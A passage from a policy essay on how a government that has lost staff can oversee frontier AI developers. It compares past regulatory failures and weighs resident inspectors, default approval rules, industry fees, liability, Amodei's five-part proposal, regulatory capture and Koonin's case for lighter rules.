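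Tainter's later work includes deliberate simplification as one of three outcomes, alongside collapse and growth sustained by new sources of energy. His example is the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire. It lost its richest provinces to Arab armies in the seventh century and could no longer pay its soldiers, even after halving their pay twice. So it gave them land in return for hereditary military service. Soldiers fed themselves, the state could manage with a much simpler tax system, and provincial civil government merged into the army.

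Tainter calls this strategy "truly rare in the history of complex societies" and credits it with the empire's recovery. One drawback was that few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. The largest gains in territory came after 840, nearly two centuries later, so other causes must have contributed.

The American cuts and the Byzantine reform had different motives, but the more important difference is that the Byzantines removed a task, whereas the United States mostly removed people and left the tasks in place. An equivalent reform for the IRS would simplify the tax code enough that it needed fewer examiners. The administration did order agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for every new one they issued. But repealing a rule usually takes the same consultation and legal work as writing one, so an agency that has lost its experienced staff is badly placed to simplify its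 rules.

Even if the government as a whole is too complex, its oversight of frontier AI need not be. In the invented example, adding one unit to an office at *C* = 1 gains a benefit of about 8, while removing one from an office at *C* = 64 loses only about 1.3. The small US testing centre is much more like the first office, so a government that believed Tainter would have good reason to move money to it from larger and older programmes.

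## What the cases have in common, and which designs a weakened government can run

A small, skilled office achieves little if nobody has to answer its questions or act on its findings. The overseers in the eight cases, which range from savings and loans to frontier AI, had very different combinations of authority, skill and access.

| Case | Legal authority | Technical capacity | Access to information | Speed | Result |
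|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-district thrifts, 1983–85 | Broad, but too little money to close firms | Almost no field staff | Broad in law, rarely used | Over two years to get outside help | Risky lending rose |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Strong | 42 to 47 people for all Boeing airliners | Mostly through Boeing | Engineers missed a change made during certification | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| CAISSI | Cannot compel anyone | Skilled but small | Voluntary | 20 months to a first test with Scale AI | Few published findings on US models |
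| Chip export controls | Strong | Few inspectors, much experience lost | Weak abroad | 62-day average wait for a licence | Large-scale smuggling |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | Doubtful | Unknown | A partner's demonstration | Order three days after release | Two models offline for 19 days |
| British institute | Cannot compel anyone | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary, interrupted for 17 days | Tests before release | Dozens of flaws found |
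| EU AI Office | Strong for models on sale | 71 enforcement staff | Compulsory for models on sale | First requests within 2.5 months | No decision yet |
| California's SB 53 | Narrow | Two posts proposed to receive reports | Developers' own reports | 15 days to report | State required no report of the Hugging Face hack |

### Relying on the company's own account

In the clearest failures, officials relied on a company's account and could not tell it was incomplete. The thrifts' filings showed rising capital while their real capital fell. The FAA's engineers worked from an outdated description of Boeing's software, and BIS left Nvidia to judge whether a customer in Singapore was genuine. Oversight went better when outsiders checked for themselves, as the borrowed examiners did in 1986 and the British testers do now.

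Legal authority made surprisingly little difference at this first step. Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities without the power to demand anything, whereas the FAA could have demanded almost anything from Boeing. Authority matters more later, when someone has to make a company fix a flaw it would rather leave alone. It also protects access if a company stops cooperating voluntarily.

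The failures had different causes, and a shortage of staff was only one of them. Hiring more people would have helped the thrift regulators a great deal and probably helped the FAA somewhat, but it would not have added any names to the Entity List, where the obstacle seems to have been diplomacy.

None of the eight cases combined strong authority, ample technical capacity and independent access. The EU comes closest, but it has had its enforcement powers only since August. How well a government with all three could oversee frontier AI is therefore unknown. Eight cases are also too few to show how often oversight fails, especially because investigators mostly study failures.

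The withdrawal of Fable 5 doesn't fit the pattern. The Commerce Department had doubtful authority and published no test, but Anthropic complied within hours. BIS has much clearer powers over chips, yet smugglers comply far less. Anthropic probably complied because it is a large, visible company with a lot to lose. A weakened government can evidently stop a developer like that very quickly, but it may be much worse at judging when it should.

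### What each design requires

Designs differ in which of the five steps of oversight need government experts and in what happens when those experts are missing. The ratings below are rough judgments of how much scarce expertise the state itself must supply.

| Design | Find out | Judge | Decide | Enforce | Correct | If staff are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published plans and incident reports | Low | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Reports go unread |
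| Private audits | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Poor audits pass |
| Specialist testing unit | High | High | Low | None | High | Models go untested |
| Chip controls | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Licences stall and smuggling grows |
| Inspectors inside developers | High | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Desks stand empty |
| Liability and insurance | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Courts still hear claims, after the harm |
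| Pause until a test is passed | Low | High | Low | Medium | High | Models wait |

Disclosure and private audits shift the work of gathering information to companies, but someone in government still has to recognise a bad report. A testing unit can gather information and assess it, but has to pass its results to someone with the power to act on them. Chip controls mostly need inspectors and investigators, who are easier to recruit than people who understand frontier models.

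### Inspectors stationed inside developers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It has normally kept at least two full-time inspectors at each site. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office and the same access as its own employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC has also limited how long an inspector can stay at one plant, usually to seven years, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they watch.

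Resident inspectors address the weakness that the failed cases share, which is that the regulator had to wait for a company to write something down. But inspectors also have to recognise what matters and get it to someone who can act on it. At the FAA, for example, the staff who knew about the change to MCAS were not the ones certifying the 737 MAX.

Resident NRC inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio missed one of the worst safety problems in the industry's history. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the corrosion but had relied on inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, by contrast, found many of the bank's problems but did not make it fix them quickly enough.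 When the bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

Assigning two inspectors to each of six frontier developers would take only 12 people. Assigning four to each would take 24 and allow separate specialists in security, biology, model behaviour and training. The inspectors would need the right to search internal messages, training records and activity logs, since walking around an AI company's offices reveals very little. They would also be among the people the companies they inspect most wanted to hire. One advantage for a weakened government is that Congress can count vacant inspector posts more easily than it can tell whether anyone has read an incident report properly.

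### Rules that act by default

A default rule determines what happens if officials do nothing. American drug law has used two opposite defaults. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, found the application incomplete and kept asking for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress reversed the default in 1962, and since then companies have needed FDA approval before selling a new drug.

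Whether a model can launch before its review is finished matters most when an agency is short of people. Suppose developers submit 24 models a year and a testing office that has lost half its staff can test only ten. If models may launch automatically after 30 days, 14 of the 24 go out untested. If every model must wait for a result, none goes out untested, but after a year 14 are in the queue and the last of them will wait about 17 months. The 30-day limit on reviews under Executive Order 14409 makes that voluntary scheme more like the drug law of 1938 than that of 1962.

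The default also affects whether companies want the office to be well staffed. They gain from a regulator that cannot keep up if silence means approval, but they have a reason to lobby for more reviewers if silence means delay. In the second case, they may instead lobby to abolish the rule, and a 17-month queue would give them a strong argument.

A pause before public release is fairly easy to enforce, because anyone can see that a company has launched a product. A pause on training or internal use is much harder to enforce, since outsiders may never learn that it was broken. Both kinds of pause also depend on a good safety test, and an agency that cannot write one might give a dangerous model official approval.

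### Fees paid by industry

Drug companies spent years complaining about slow reviews, and in 1992 they accepted a law that charged them fees to pay for more FDA reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines for most reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's public funding above a set level, so that the fees add to that funding rather than replace it.

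GAO reported in 2002 that the FDA's median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But the share of the FDA's budget that went to its other activities also fell, which is a warning for any agency that charges for one service and has other duties.

The effect on safety is less clear. GAO found that 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, and 3.47% in the eight years after. One fewer withdrawal in the later period would have erased the difference. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew.

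Deadlines may do more harm than fees. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA's approvals clustered just before its deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems once on sale. This may be partly because difficult applications take longer, but data from the agency's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines also cut short the last stage of discussion.

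Fees would suit frontier AI because its developers are few and rich. Six of them could cover IFP's $84 million centre for $14 million each. A law could charge the fee without promising a decision by a fixed date. But money does not guarantee staff. The FDA dismissed staff in 2025 even though companies pay for most of its drug programme, and its parent department's assurance that reviewers were exempt did not cover all their support staff. A fee-funded AI office would need exemptions from hiring freezes and normal pay limits, or it might be unable to hire the people it could afford.

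### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability requires the least government capacity, because injured people bring the cases and both sides pay for their own experts. Courts can also make a company hand over internal documents that a voluntary testing centre would never see. The drawback is that lawsuits usually come after the harm.

A company also has no reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth $2.5 billion a year to society. But a developer with only $100 billion to lose would save an average of $500 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it will not pay for it.

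Compulsory insurance guarantees some compensation and gives the insurer a reason to check its client. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured long before most governments did. For nuclear power, US law requires $500 million of cover for each large plant and makes operators share further costs, up to about $16 billion. Compensation beyond that depends on Congress. In the invented example, a $10 billion policy would make the safeguard worth only $50 million a year to the insurer, too little to change the developer's decision.

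Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, argue that insurers in general do less to reduce risk than many scholars have supposed. An insurance requirement for AI would probably work best for moderate, recurring harms, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. A clerk could check that a developer had a valid policy, but setting the amount of cover would take more skill.

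### Amodei's five proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in November 2026 that combines several of these designs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants developers to slow down. The law would have five parts, which Parekh (2026) describes in more detail in *AI*, a two-part newsletter on the essay.

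The staffing figures below are rough estimates. They assume six developers that each produce four frontier models a year. Officials would receive two risk assessments for each model, one when training starts and another when internal use begins, for a total of 48 a year. If two experts spent two weeks on each assessment, the work would fill about five full-time posts. The figure for testing comes from IFP's costs for developing and running evaluations.

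| Proposal | Who would do the work | Experts needed | If they are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Developers write them, officials read them | About 5 | Nobody questions them |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed third parties | About 110 | Models go untested |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | 12 to 24 | Nobody checks the company's account |
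| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Developers wait, evaluators check | Few extra | Honest developers still wait |
| Capability thresholds | A qualified agency | About 10 | Depends on the default |

The total is about 140 to 150 experts, which would cost around $65 million a year at IFP's rates. Britain's institute is already most of the way to that size, but CAISSI would have to grow at least fourfold. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei suggested letting the centre decide when a pause is warranted. The centre, which has no permanent director, would then have the power to stop the most valuable projects of some of the world's richest companies.

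Most of the 110 testers would spend their time inventing and updating tests, and running the tests takes far fewer people. If three specialists spent two weeks on each of Parekh's four risks (biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security), testing 24 models would take about 13 full-time staff. A government that could hire only 20 people might therefore buy or borrow tests and concentrate on running them, as long as a few of the 20 could spot a bad test.

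Licensed private testers could do some of the work that a weakened government can't. Anthropic has already given employee-like access to METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is also a commercial partner of Anthropic, which shows why someone in government would have to decide which testers count as independent.

The waiting period needs the fewest extra staff. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If a developer finished a better model every 90 days, it could use each one to work on the next for 76 days under a 14-day wait, 30 days under a 60-day wait, and not at all under a 90-day wait.

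However, the wait would apply only to a "significantly" more capable model, so a developer might improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was significant. Officials would need testers to settle that argument. They would also need evaluators inside the company, because nobody outside can see which model the company is using in its research.

Whether a weakened government can run the capability thresholds depends on how Congress words the law. If the law lets an agency block a model that lacks adequate safeguards, an agency without experts will block nothing or will act on rumours. If the law bars developers from proceeding until the agency is satisfied, a shortage of experts will stop them all. In Parekh's summary, the government "could block" a training run, which sounds like the first, weaker version. Amodei also wants a defined procedure so that decisions are not arbitrary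 or secret. That would improve on the Fable 5 order but would require lawyers as well as scientists.

Liability would remain in force. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey the new law. States could also set stricter rules than the federal ones. Both provisions are useful in case the federal agency stops working.

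Congress may not pass any of it. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had earlier compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and the new plan requires a great deal from those institutions.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading firms. David Sacks made that charge against Amodei's plan, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Sacks argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot. His point about fixed costs is right in principle. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue,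 and 10% for one with $100 million.

But as Parekh notes, the plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of small models would pay nothing. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. If Congress extended the rules to those models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

Anthropic certainly has interests at stake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had just gone public and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. The rise is weak evidence about the proposed law, because the same essay announced a delay to the company's next model and much else. Karpf (2026), responding to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already observed that Anthropic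 was winning the race it wanted to slow.

A leading AI company can gain from rules that preserve companies' current positions. Capability thresholds might do that if the agency accepted the leader's safeguards as the standard for everyone else. The waiting period would probably weaken the leader's position. In Anthropic's own version, it applies to a model that advances the frontier, so it would delay whoever is ahead while rivals caught up. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, a company could lose its lead during a 90-day wait.

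Other companies ask for less. OpenAI's leaders published a similar call on the same day, but Parekh found no role for government in it and no means of enforcement. A company that wanted only to look responsible would find that kind of proposal easier to make.

In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) accepts that AI needs regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A government with few experts will find that advice hard to follow, because the companies employ most of the people who could draft the rules. Losing technical capacity makes a government more likely to be captured by the companies it regulates, even when no one intends it. Hiring a few experts before writing the law would probably do more to prevent capture than rejecting whatever the companies suggest.

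### Koonin's case for doing less

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary at the Energy Department, argues that ambitious AI rules can be worse than modest ones. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts rules on how people use AI within a country. The target is any attempt to control the development of more capable AI worldwide, which Koonin thinks will fail for three reasons:

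- Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a model is a set of files that anyone can copy in seconds, and training one looks like other computing.
- Countries keep agreements while they are cheap and break them when they become costly. AI brings military power, so the temptation to cheat is strong.
- AI also brings better medicine, forecasts and farming, which makes restraint harder to sustain than restraint in nuclear weapons.

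Koonin concludes that schemes based on comprehensive control waste resources, burden the companies that comply and create "the illusion of safety without substance". Koonin proposes that developers keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents. A government body could inspect these records in confidence and require fixes. Public money would go to defending infrastructure against AI attacks and to research on how models work internally.

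This argument holds whether or not a government has lost staff, but a shortage strengthens it. A rule that nobody enforces can falsely reassure the public, as Gujarat's pollution audits did. Unenforced rules also favour firms that ignore them. Checking trivial requirements takes up the time of the few experts an agency has.

Koonin overstates how easily frontier developers could escape supervision. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can partly track, though "a credit card and a cloud account" may be enough to build a capable one. A developer that moved abroad to avoid supervision, as Koonin suggests one could, would still want American customers, investors and chips. In June, Anthropic obeyed an order far harsher than any a supervisor would give.

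The alternative also requires more skill than it appears to, because officials who read confidential test results and demand fixes need much the same skill as officials who approve a release. Koonin warns that record-keeping rules can decay into "compliance theater", and this can happen when too few officials are able to interpret the records.

Governments can better address the danger of unenforceable rules by choosing designs that fail safely. If every AI expert left the government tomorrow, injured people could still sue, developers would still need insurance, and a model that required approval would stay off the market. But if a rule allowed release unless officials objected within 30 days, the same departures would remove the check, and the public might not notice for years.

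Failing safely delays useful products, so Koonin's point about AI's benefits applies fully here. Patients wait for a drug while the FDA is short of reviewers, and they would wait for a useful model too. A government should therefore require approval only for the few models whose release could do the gravest harm, and rely on liability and incident reports for the rest. It should also expect pressure to let a delayed model through. The law could allow that only if a named official published the reasons and the permission expired after a few months, conditions that require no technical staff.
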